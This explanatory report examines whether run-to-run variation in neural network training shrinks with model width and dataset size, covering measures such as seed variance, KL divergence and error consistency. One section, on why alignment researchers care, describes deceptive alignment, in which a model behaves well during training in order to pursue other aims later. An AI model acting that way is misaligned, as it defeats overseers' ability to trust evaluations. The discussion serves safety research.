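# Whether path dependence in neural network training shrinks as models and datasets grow

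## What is path dependence in training, and how is it measured?

Path dependence is the sensitivity of a trained model's behaviour to details of its training, including chance details that carry no information about the task. Training involves many random choices, so training the same network twice with the same data and settings normally produces two different models. They may behave almost identically, or they may differ in ways that matter to their users. It is hard to test whether such differences shrink as models and datasets grow to the largest scales. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developers have little reason to repeat that expense just to measure how much the results vary. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models, and the findings depend considerably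 on what the researchers chose to measure.

### From the seed to the finished model

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on to the next. Every connection between two units has a weight, which is the strength of that connection. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network's width is the number of units in each layer. Connecting a layer of 1,000 units to another layer of 1,000 takes a million weights, and connecting 2,000 to 2,000 takes four million, so the parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width if the number of layers stays fixed.

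Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how bad the network's predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. The part of the loss that a better model could remove is called the reducible loss.

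The random choices come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), a comparison of network designs, explains that changing the seed changes the network's initial weights and the order of the data batches. A run is one complete training from a given starting point, and seed variance is how much a measured quantity differs among runs that are identical except for the seed.

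Developers train large models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the base model. All later training is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, while reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's outputs to make the rewarded kind more frequent. Each stage involves its own random choices, so runs can diverge at any stage, and a finding about pretraining may not hold for post-training.

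Developers want a network to generalize, meaning to behave well on inputs that were not in its training data, but the training data alone rarely determines how it will do so. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a simple example in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A network learns to sort images into two classes, where one class is always a blue shape of one kind and the other is always a red shape of another kind. Then the experimenter swaps the colours. A network that sorts by colour and a network that sorts by shape did equally well in training, but they now give opposite answers. According to Hubinger, networks consistently go by colour. Since the data doesn't force that choice, it must come from something about the training process, which researchers call its inductive bias.

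### Two pictures of where runs end up

The colour example has a reassuring side, since every run makes the same choice. Path dependence concerns the cases where runs might not. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined it as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process", and added the dynamics of training to the definition. They then broke the idea into eight properties, which they thought could vary separately:

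- how much the final models differ across runs with different seeds;
- how much they differ after small changes to the training setup, such as two labs' separate implementations of one recipe;
- whether the differences fall into a few distinct clusters or along a spectrum;
- whether a model that enters one cluster early stays there;
- how well an inspection halfway through training predicts the final model;
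- how far a small early intervention can change the outcome;
- whether the internal mechanisms that form early survive to the end;
- whether a static rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", can predict the result without a step-by-step account of training.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that these properties tend to occur together and called this a "general factor of path dependence", but they said explicitly that it was a hypothesis. From here on, this report focuses on the first property listed, variance across runs. Its advantage is that anyone with enough computing power can measure it by retraining with a different seed and comparing the results.

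Seed variance also captures only part of path dependence, as an exchange in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post shows. One commenter expected essentially no path dependence in most current architectures because results replicate so well. Another replied with a toy network, two layers deep and 500 units wide. If the experimenter applies a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps and then removes it, the network settles on a different boundary between the classes than it does with no penalty, and the difference lasts for at least 5,000 further steps. The second commenter argued that almost every random start might lead to one end state while a simple deliberate nudge leads to another. The first commenter accepted this but declined to call it path dependence, though it counts under the definition above. Low seed variance is therefore good evidence that chance does not decide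 the outcome, but much weaker evidence that a developer's choices do not.

In his talk, Hubinger distinguishes high from low path dependence. When path dependence is high, different training runs converge on very different models, so predicting the final model requires considering what forms first, how much each step improves performance, and how many things have to happen in sequence. When it is low, similar training processes all converge on essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on, and only the data and some general preference for simplicity matter.

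He cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cited an experiment in which fine-tuned copies of one language model, BERT, generalized very differently, and reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns the task and sometimes learns almost nothing. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic goes a very long time without finding a general solution and then arrives at the exact algorithm. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that gradient descent (the step-by-step lowering of the loss) finds a given solution with the probability of drawing that solution at random from the initial weights, given that it performs well. The two probabilities were fairly close, which suggests that the route taken by gradient descent has little effect on which solution it finds.

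In 2022, Hubinger leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" on balance, but he stressed that both high and low path dependence remained real possibilities, with a continuum between them. His caution seems reasonable, because the evidence on one side comes from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and the evidence on the other comes from small networks trained from scratch, so the two sides may not conflict. None of the evidence, as he used it, compared a small model with a large one, so his slight lean is not a claim about how path dependence changes with scale.

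### Why alignment researchers care

Hubinger became interested in path dependence because he was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. During training, such a model acts just like one that has the intended goals. If both fit the data equally well, which one a developer gets depends on inductive bias and, if path dependence is high, perhaps partly on luck.

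Path dependence affects how exactly one lab must copy another's training recipe to get a safe model. Hebbar and Hubinger reasoned that if path dependence is high, the copy may have to be very exact, especially if a model's goals are more sensitive to small changes than its abilities are, which they thought likely. A lab could then reproduce the abilities but not the safety, and see nothing wrong on its benchmarks. They also noted that if abilities and goals are closely coupled, a careless copy would damage the abilities too, and the lab would notice. If path dependence is low, small departures from the recipe should do little harm.

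Path dependence also affects how much a safety check on one model reveals about the next. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguished consistency over time (whether the half-trained model predicts the finished one) from consistency between runs (whether one finished model predicts another from a slightly different run). High path dependence favours checks during training, since features that form early tend to persist. Low path dependence favours checks on a finished model from a similar run, since such runs produce similar models. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether a developer always has just one of these checks available, and Hubinger allowed in his talk that both kinds of prediction might work at once. Variance across runs directly measures only consistency between runs. If that variance falls with scale, a developer who thoroughly examines one large model learns more about the next one trained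 the same way, including its bad properties, which would be as reproducible as the good ones.

### Five measures, from lenient to strict

How much the random seed appears to matter in language models depends on the measure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises studies finding that repeated pretraining runs are broadly stable apart from identifiable outliers, that fine-tuning varies substantially with both initial weights and data order, and that models keep a detectable fingerprint of their starting seed. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The main measures are below, starting with the easiest to satisfy.

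The most lenient measure of path dependence is the standard deviation, across several training runs, of the final loss on text or images held out from training. The loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, so differences between runs on individual predictions largely cancel.

Another measure is the spread between runs in scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Scores are closer to what users care about, but they too are averages, which can hide large differences between runs on individual questions. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of getting each of 10,000 questions right, independently of the other questions and the other runs. The standard deviation of the score between runs is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, so the runs look practically identical by score alone. Yet on any given question there is a 32% chance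 that one of two runs is right and the other wrong. A longer benchmark would shrink the spread of scores further without changing that 32%.

Per-item agreement is how often two models give the same answer to the same question. It can reveal differences between models that have equal average scores. A common variant counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

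A stricter test compares the probabilities behind the answers. If one model assigns probability p(s) to each possible output s and another assigns q(s), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the sum over all s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of what this adds to comparing answers. In the first, one model puts probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 on two options and another puts 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, but their probabilities are nearly the same, and the divergence is about 0.0008. In the second, one model puts 0.99 and 0.01 on the options and the other puts 0.51 and 0.49. Both pick the same answer, but the divergence is about 0.62.

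Some researchers have used correlations between runs' predictions for the same purpose. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, explain why correlations can mislead. Two untrained networks both spread probability almost evenly over all tokens, so their outputs are nearly the same, but their correlation is close to zero because the small deviations are noise. Two models that have learned only word frequencies, and differ only in how sharply they favour frequent words, would have a correlation close to one although their distributions differ. Using the divergence instead, Fehlauer and colleagues found a stretch of pretraining in which runs grow less alike while each run's loss keeps falling.

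The measures so far differ in strictness. Two runs that assign the same probabilities on every test input also give the same answers and get the same scores and loss. But runs with the same scores or loss can give different answers, and even runs that give the same answers can assign different probabilities.

Out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on inputs of a kind that the training data did not cover, is the most demanding test, though it stands somewhat outside the chain. The loss pushes every run towards the same target on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so two runs that match on everything else can still behave differently there, as the colour-sorting and shape-sorting networks would. There is also no natural average to take, since nobody can sample from everything the training data left out. Experimenters have to pick particular unfamiliar inputs, and the result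 depends on which ones they pick. Another commenter on the post by Hebbar and Hubinger guessed at "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". If that guess is right, the lenient measures should show convergence with scale first, and the strict ones later, if at all.

### Accurate runs agree anyway

Per-item agreement has a trap in it, and the trap matters a great deal for any claim about scale, because larger models are more accurate. Two runs whose errors have nothing to do with each other still match on some questions by luck. Goel and colleagues give the formula, which goes back to earlier work on comparing image classifiers with people. If the runs have accuracies a and b, the expected rate of matching on right or wrong is

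a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b),

the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For two runs that are each 60% accurate this gives 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. For two that are each 95% accurate it gives 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. Agreement has risen by almost forty points and the errors are exactly as unrelated as before.

Is that a fall in path dependence? In one sense, yes. A user who switches from one of the 95% runs to the other will notice a difference on fewer than one question in ten, against almost one in two for the weaker pair. But someone who wants to know whether runs fail in the same places has learned nothing from the rise. For that purpose researchers use error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could have remained:

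κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that the two runs' errors are independent, and 1 means that the runs are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Two runs with 60% accuracy have κ = 0.5 if they are both right or both wrong on 76% of questions. Two runs with 95% accuracy need to match on about 95.3% of questions to reach the same value. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two models are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's response to a given question, if it otherwise responds independently at its usual accuracy. Runs that differ only in their seed often have nearly equal accuracies, so this interpretation suits them better than it suits most other comparisons.

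High accuracy does not guarantee a shared pattern of errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from filled silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with the people's errors as the people were with one another's. The study compared models with humans, not models trained from different seeds.

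Error consistency is less reliable near perfect accuracy, where large models operate, because few errors are left to compare. Two models that are each 95% accurate on 400 questions get about 20 wrong each, and if their errors are independent, the expected number of shared mistakes is one. If one model makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is zero, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. Klein and colleagues found by simulation that with a true κ of 0.5 and 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide. They also found that the estimate tends to be too low when there are few questions and accuracies are close to the ceiling. A small test set could therefore make strong models look more path-dependent than they are. Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues built a variant that uses the models' full probabilities.

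No single measure avoids all of these problems. KL divergence distinguishes between different mistakes but doesn't correct for accuracy. For claims about scale, it is sensible to report both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

### Three runs are very few

Every one of these measures needs several runs, and runs are expensive, so experimenters often use only three or five. That is enough for a rough average but gives a poor estimate of spread, which is what matters here. GraphPad's *Confidence interval of a standard deviation*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, lists how far the true standard deviation may lie from a sample's estimate. The table applies the guide's factors to a made-up case in which the runs' benchmark scores have an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

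| Number of runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | 95% interval for an estimate of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 0.26 to 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.30 to 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 0.44 to 0.58 |

With three runs, the true standard deviation could be half the estimate or six times the estimate. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a standard deviation cannot fall below zero. This is a problem because three runs that happen to land close together will make training look much steadier than it is.

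Comparisons of run-to-run variation between model sizes are even less reliable, because both estimates are uncertain. With three runs at each of two sizes, the standard test for a difference in variances is significant at the 5% level only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other. With ten runs at each size, the required ratio is about two. A finding that the standard deviation halves from one size to the next therefore needs around ten runs per size if there is no other evidence for it. Halving the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is a smaller change and takes more than thirty runs per size to detect. Consistent trends across many sizes or tasks can make up for fewer runs, as long as the tasks provide independent evidence.

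All of these figures assume that results follow a normal distribution, which is not always true of training. In the aerodynamics study, researchers trained a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a recent design in which the connections carry adjustable curves instead of single weights, with 468 seeds. Some of the seeds led to very large errors on held-out data. An ordinary network trained with several hundred seeds was relatively robust. Rare failures of this kind are easy to miss. If one seed in fifty goes badly wrong, ten runs will contain no failure about 82% of the time, and three runs about 94% of the time. The experimenter will then report a small standard deviation that does not reflect the failures.

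### Absolute spread and share of the error

Even a well-measured spread can be read in two ways, and the readings can point in opposite directions as models grow. The usual tool is a decomposition of the error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the average prediction over many runs, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Inherent noise in the data adds a third term, which no model can remove. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a much larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. The larger model's runs are more alike because its variance is lower. But variance makes up three fifths of its error, compared with a quarter of the small model's, because bias fell proportionally more than variance did.

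*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a related setting, that total error and variance can fall together while the share of error due to variance rises. The study asked each model the same questions many times and split its errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). Within the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models made fewer errors overall. The inconsistent share of the error shrank with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate toy task, they trained networks of increasing size to imitate an optimisation procedure, and larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. As they point out, the randomness in the Qwen3 experiments comes from the prompts and from sampling the answers of one fixed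 model, not from retraining it with another seed. Their results are therefore not evidence about seed variance itself.

Variance's share of the error also limits how much error an ensemble can remove. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models, and averaging E independent runs cuts the variance to 1/E of its original value while leaving the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues observed this 1/E decline when they averaged repeated answers from a single model. In the made-up example above, a large ensemble could remove at most a quarter of the small models' error and 60% of the large models' error.

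Whether to use the absolute spread or the share depends on the question. A company that wants to replace one run with another without customers noticing should look at the absolute spread. A safety team that examines one run for rare failures and wants to know whether the next run will fail in the same places has more reason to look at the share, since the remaining failures may be few and still differ from run to run.

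## Does the random seed matter less as networks get wider?

The initial weights are one of the two things that a seed fixes. Theory predicts that the error due to their randomness shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the network's width. Researchers check this by splitting error into squared bias and variance, as in the previous section, with the average taken over seeds.

Take one test input x whose correct value is y. Let f(x) be the output of a run with a particular seed, and let f̄(x) be the average output over all seeds. The error is then the squared bias plus the seed variance:

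average of (f(x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))².

Multiplying out the square also produces a cross term, but it is zero because the runs' deviations from their own average cancel.

An ensemble of E runs has the same bias as a single run but only 1/E of the variance, so comparing their errors gives both the variance and the squared bias. For example, if single runs have an average error of 0.100 and an ensemble of five has an error of 0.084, the difference of 0.016 is four fifths of the variance. The variance is therefore 0.020 and the squared bias is 0.080. This split is exact only for squared error. For the logarithmic loss used in language models, researchers use the gap in loss between a single run and a large ensemble as a working measure of variance.

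### Averaging over units

The 1/N prediction is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is the average of the units' contributions:

f(x) = (a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + a_N(x)) / N.

Before training, the contributions are independent random draws with a common variance s², so their sum has variance N × s². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves s²/N.

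In a wide network, the trained units are still almost independent draws from one common distribution, even though each unit's gradient depends on the output of the whole network. That output is already nearly the same for every seed, so a unit with given starting weights receives nearly the same gradient in every run. Mathematicians call this persistence of near-independence "propagation of chaos".

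At fixed depth, the parameter count n grows roughly as the square of the width N, so the variance should fall as n^(−1/2) and the standard deviation as n^(−1/4). Halving the variance therefore takes about four times as many parameters, and halving the standard deviation takes about sixteen times as many.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its output is positive, its average output across runs on some input is 0.05, and the standard deviation between runs is 2/√width. At width 100 the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 40% of runs answer "no". At width 10,000 it is 0.02, and about 0.6% of runs answer "no".

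Runs continue to disagree on inputs whose average output across runs is close to zero. The band of such inputs narrows only as 1/√N, where N is the width, so disagreement on individual answers should fall more slowly than the variance. The extra test error falls faster than disagreement, because near a good decision boundary a flipped answer is almost as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, argued that this extra error grows as the square of the distance the boundary moves. If so, making a network ten times wider cuts the extra error to a tenth but the disagreement only to about a third.

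The same study tested the parameter version of the law on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with 20 runs per size. The fluctuations peaked at the size where a network could barely fit its training examples, so the law holds only for larger networks, where the fluctuations fell about as predicted. Among these larger networks, an ensemble of 20 had nearly the same test error at every size, which suggests that single networks improved with size mainly because their seed variance fell.

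### Scaling the weights and the learning rate

Widening a network also requires choosing how the initial weights and learning rate change with width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) set out the main choices in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Suppose the output layer is multiplied by α/√N, where N is the width, and the learning rate is set so that the output changes at the same speed at every width. The features, which are the values the hidden layers compute, then change at a speed proportional to 1/(α√N).

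Neural-tangent scaling keeps α constant, so features at width 10,000 change a tenth as fast as at width 100. In the infinite-width limit they don't change, and the network predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Maximal-update scaling, also known as mean-field scaling or μP, sets α to 1/√N, so features change equally fast at every width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had applied this scaling to language models as large as GPT-3.

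The two scalings also differ before training starts. Neural-tangent scaling divides the sum of contributions by √N instead of N, so the variance of the initial output is the same at every width. Some of that randomness can survive training on a limited dataset, but researchers can remove it by subtracting the initial output. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues did this in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019). They trained 20 networks per setting on pictures of clothes and found that the variance between the trained networks fell as 1/N whether or not the features changed during training.

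A claim about wider networks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaling. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that a suitable choice of constants can always make two scalings agree at one width, so the choice of scaling affects only how different widths relate. Vyas and colleagues matched neural-tangent and maximal-update scaling at width 128 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wider networks then trained more slowly and did worse with neural-tangent scaling. With maximal-update scaling, they trained slightly faster, and their behaviour stabilised at smaller widths.

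Feature learning also affects how large the fluctuations are at a given width N. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, collected a network's predictions and the similarities between its hidden activations into one list, q. They showed that the probability of a given q across random initial weights is proportional to exp(N × S(q)), where S depends on the task and the training set-up. As N grows, q concentrates around the value at which S peaks, with variance proportional to 1/N. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance at a given width but did not change the 1/N rate.

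Across 1,000 two-layer networks with 256 units, each trained on a single example, the variance of the prediction for a new input ended lower when feature learning was stronger. With frozen features, a random error in the kernel lasts throughout training. When features move, errors in the predictions and changes in the kernel affect each other, which reduces the final variance. In a deeper, four-layer linear network, however, stronger feature learning could raise the peak of the variance partway through training, although the kernel's fluctuations relative to its average ended smaller.

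Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer image networks on CIFAR-10, eight per width. At the same point in training, the wider networks had higher variance because they learned faster, but at equal training accuracy they consistently had lower variance. Comparing seeds across widths after a fixed number of steps could therefore suggest the opposite effect of width. The simple law also has limits. Second-order terms became visible below a width of about 100, and in a two-layer model the leading formula failed once there were about as many training examples as units.

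### Networks of realistic width

Most of these networks are tiny. Vyas and colleagues asked whether networks of practical widths already behave like infinitely wide ones. They used maximal-update scaling and mostly trained the networks on fresh data, as in language model pretraining. They counted a quantity as consistent if, beyond some width, its values stayed within a small interval.

| Task | Network | Training | Width at which runs became nearly consistent |
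|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18, an image network | One pass through the data | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths are within the range used in practice, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. The agreement extended beyond average loss to individual predictions. Vyas and colleagues tracked the score each network gave to the correct answer for one test image or one hidden word. As width grew, these scores converged throughout training, and their average distance from the widest network's scores across the test set shrank. The attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on the others, also became nearly identical.

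Most of these comparisons were between networks of different widths, while the question here is about different seeds at one width. But two networks of different widths cannot have the same initial weights, so if they agree closely on individual test points, the initial weights cannot matter much. When the team trained several seeds per width, the variance across seeds fell in inverse proportion to width.

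Differences between seeds did not explain all of the narrow networks' extra error, because an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. On the harder tasks, this remaining bias was much larger than the variance. Vyas and colleagues traced it to the average kernel. Narrow and wide networks had nearly the same set of learning speeds, but in narrow networks more of the task depended on the slowly learned components. This bias affects every narrow run in the same way, so it involves no path dependence.

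The ranking was reversed in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Geiger and colleagues, where ensembles of 20 networks with 64 channels reached about 80.7% accuracy, against about 77.5% for the widest single networks. This is probably because those networks made many passes over a small, fixed training set. When Vyas and colleagues also made many passes over a small, fixed training set, but with half of the labels deliberately corrupted, the variance was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Seed variance thus matters more when data is scarce or noisy than in a single pass through plentiful data.

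### Longer training needs wider networks

The widths in the table apply only to the training lengths beside them. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. The width needed for consistency therefore grows with training time. Vyas and colleagues warned that they had studied increasing width only at a fixed training time, not increasing both together. Developers of large models increase both, so this is a serious gap.

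The team fitted the loss late in training at different widths with the formula C × N^(−β) + D. The fits were excellent, but β differed between tasks and was far from the value of 1 that the theory of small corrections predicts, which shows that the theory no longer describes such networks well by that stage. Because the fits were to the total loss, which includes the bias, they do not show that seed variance itself departs from 1/N.

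Small differences can also compound. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) described how far each unit strays from the path it would take in an infinitely wide network. In a network of width N, randomness of order 1/√N continually adds to this deviation. Interaction between the units damps it, but it grows whenever a unit crosses a region where the loss surface is not bowl-shaped. If the deviation grew at a constant rate λ, it would be about e^(λt)/√N after time t and would stop being small at around t = ln(N)/(2λ). Multiplying the width by 100 would then delay that point by only about 2.3/λ, however wide the network already was.

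Older mathematical guarantees had this exponential form, but it seems too pessimistic. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved for a class of simple problems that the width needed grows only as a power of the training time. They also compared networks of width 4,096 and up with much wider ones. They looked for a problem in which the squared gap between the outputs fell more slowly than 1/N, where N is the narrower network's width, and found none among those they tried. They still expected this rate to fail when a fixed fraction of the units gets drawn extremely close to a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall.

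The 2026 result covers unlimited training time, provided mainly that the loss of the infinitely wide network falls faster than 1/t². If the loss falls as t^(−c), the squared gap is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as N^(−c/6), so the guaranteed rate is slower than 1/N unless c is at least 6. The proofs give little assurance about large models, because they cover networks with one hidden layer and the loss of a language model falls far more slowly than 1/t² during pretraining.

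*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) tested widths up to 65,536, with 100 seeds, in a toy model trained for a small number of steps. Networks approached their infinite-width limit under every scaling and stayed closest to it under maximal-update scaling. The size of the remaining gap varied greatly between seeds, as the theory predicts. If the gap is a normally distributed fluctuation around zero, then at any width the standard deviation of its size is about three quarters of its average size.

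### What width does not average away

A seed also fixes the order of the data, which the 1/N argument does not cover. The infinite-width theory that *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* summarises treats the initial weights as the only source of randomness. Vyas and colleagues gave their networks the same data in the same order, and early in training the batch-to-batch fluctuations in the loss matched across widths. A very wide network therefore still responds to the particular batches it receives, so two such networks with different data orders would show different fluctuations. How much of that difference lasts to the end of training depends partly on the size of the dataset.

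Initial weights alone can still affect the benchmark scores of language models with more than a billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, were relatively stable, as was a measure based on the loss. All these models were the same size, so the result does not rule out that the effect shrinks as networks get wider.

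### When two rules fit the data

The 1/N law describes small fluctuations around one typical solution, the single peak in Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula. Some training data fits several quite different rules equally well, and runs on such data may not cluster around one solution.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, they split into clusters: some counted, some checked the nesting, and a few just looked at the first symbol. Models with one layer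 never learned nesting. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, and which one they learned depended partly on the random seed.

Li and colleagues kept the hidden size at 64, so their experiment cannot show the effect of width. A simple model suggests an answer. Suppose the network learns rule A if some average over its N units is above zero early in training, and rule B if it is below. Suppose also that this average has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1/√N across seeds.

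| Width | Runs that learn rule B | Chance that two runs learn different rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 43% |
| 400 | 16% | 27% |
| 1,600 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 6,400 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

Increasing the width from 100 to 400 barely reduces the disagreement between runs, although a 1/N law would have cut it to a quarter. Increasing it from 1,600 to 6,400 nearly eliminates the disagreement. If the mean were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same changes would happen at 100 times the width, and runs of ordinary networks would split almost evenly between the two rules at every size. If the mean were exactly zero, half of the runs would learn each rule at any width.

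Exact ties do occur when a problem is symmetric. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) describes such a problem, in which tiny differences in the initial weights determine where training ends up. The possible end points have the same units in a different order, so they all compute the same function and the tie is harmless. Two rules such as counting and nesting need not compute the same function, so a tie between them may matter.

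There is some direct evidence that the random seed can matter less in wider networks. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023) trained networks to pass through given points in one dimension, which infinitely many curves can do. Networks with 1,000 hidden units varied less between runs than narrower ones, and their curves were generally more symmetric. But the training algorithm still affected which curve the network learned. Plain gradient descent tended to produce curves made of a few straight pieces, while other algorithms produced smoother ones.

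## Does more training data make separate runs more alike?

More data does not by itself make separate runs more alike. A larger dataset mainly removes error that all runs share, while the error due to the initial weights can stay the same if the network is no wider. The seed then accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. Widening the network reduces seed variance, which falls as 1/N for width N. Developers of large models increase both data and width, so whether runs become more alike depends on which effect is faster. It may also depend on whether the extra training uses new text or repeats the same text.

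### More data at a fixed width

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured the effect on a task simple enough that they could calculate how an infinitely wide network would perform. Each input was a random point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct output was a polynomial of the point's position along one hidden direction. They varied the number of training examples P from 30 to 10,000 and the width N from 30 to about 2,150. For each setting they drew 20 datasets and 20 sets of initial weights, and trained all 400 pairings until the networks fitted their examples almost perfectly. They discarded runs that did not reach this point, so their figures leave out the least successful runs. Every training step used the whole dataset, so there was no data order to vary and the seed affected only the initial weights.

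The 20-by-20 grid separates luck in the data from luck in the weights:

error = bias² + V(data) + V(weights) + V(data and weights jointly).

Averaging the 20 networks trained on one dataset removes most of the last two terms. Nearly all of the relevant variance came from the weights. As the dataset grew, averaging removed a steadily larger fraction of the error.

Atanasov and colleagues defined a critical sample size, at which the initial weights account for half of the error, and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the width. On this task, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as 1/P², where P is the sample size, while the seed variance is about 1/N for a network of width N, regardless of P. The two are therefore equal when P = √N. The table shows this pattern, simplified by setting both constants to 1.

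| Training examples P | Error at width 1,000 | Seed's share | Error at width 10,000 | Seed's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0110 | 9% | 0.0101 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.0021 | 47% | 0.0012 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 91% | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.0010 | 99% | 0.0001 | 90% |

At width 1,000, going from 100 examples to 300 barely lowers the error, because the only error left is seed variance, which more data does not reduce. On this task, each doubling of the data requires four times the width, and so about sixteen times the parameters, to keep the seed's share of the error constant.

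Feature learning delays the crossover. A trained network in these experiments predicted almost exactly as a kernel method would with the network's final kernel, so differences between seeds in that kernel carry over into the predictions. Strong feature learning reshapes the kernel towards the target in much the same way for every seed, so the random part of the kernel matters less. Atanasov and colleagues found lower seed variance with stronger feature learning at every dataset size, and a larger critical sample size. But the crossover still occurred with enough data, when even the networks with the strongest feature learning did worse than the infinitely wide kernel method, and averaging over seeds helped all of them.

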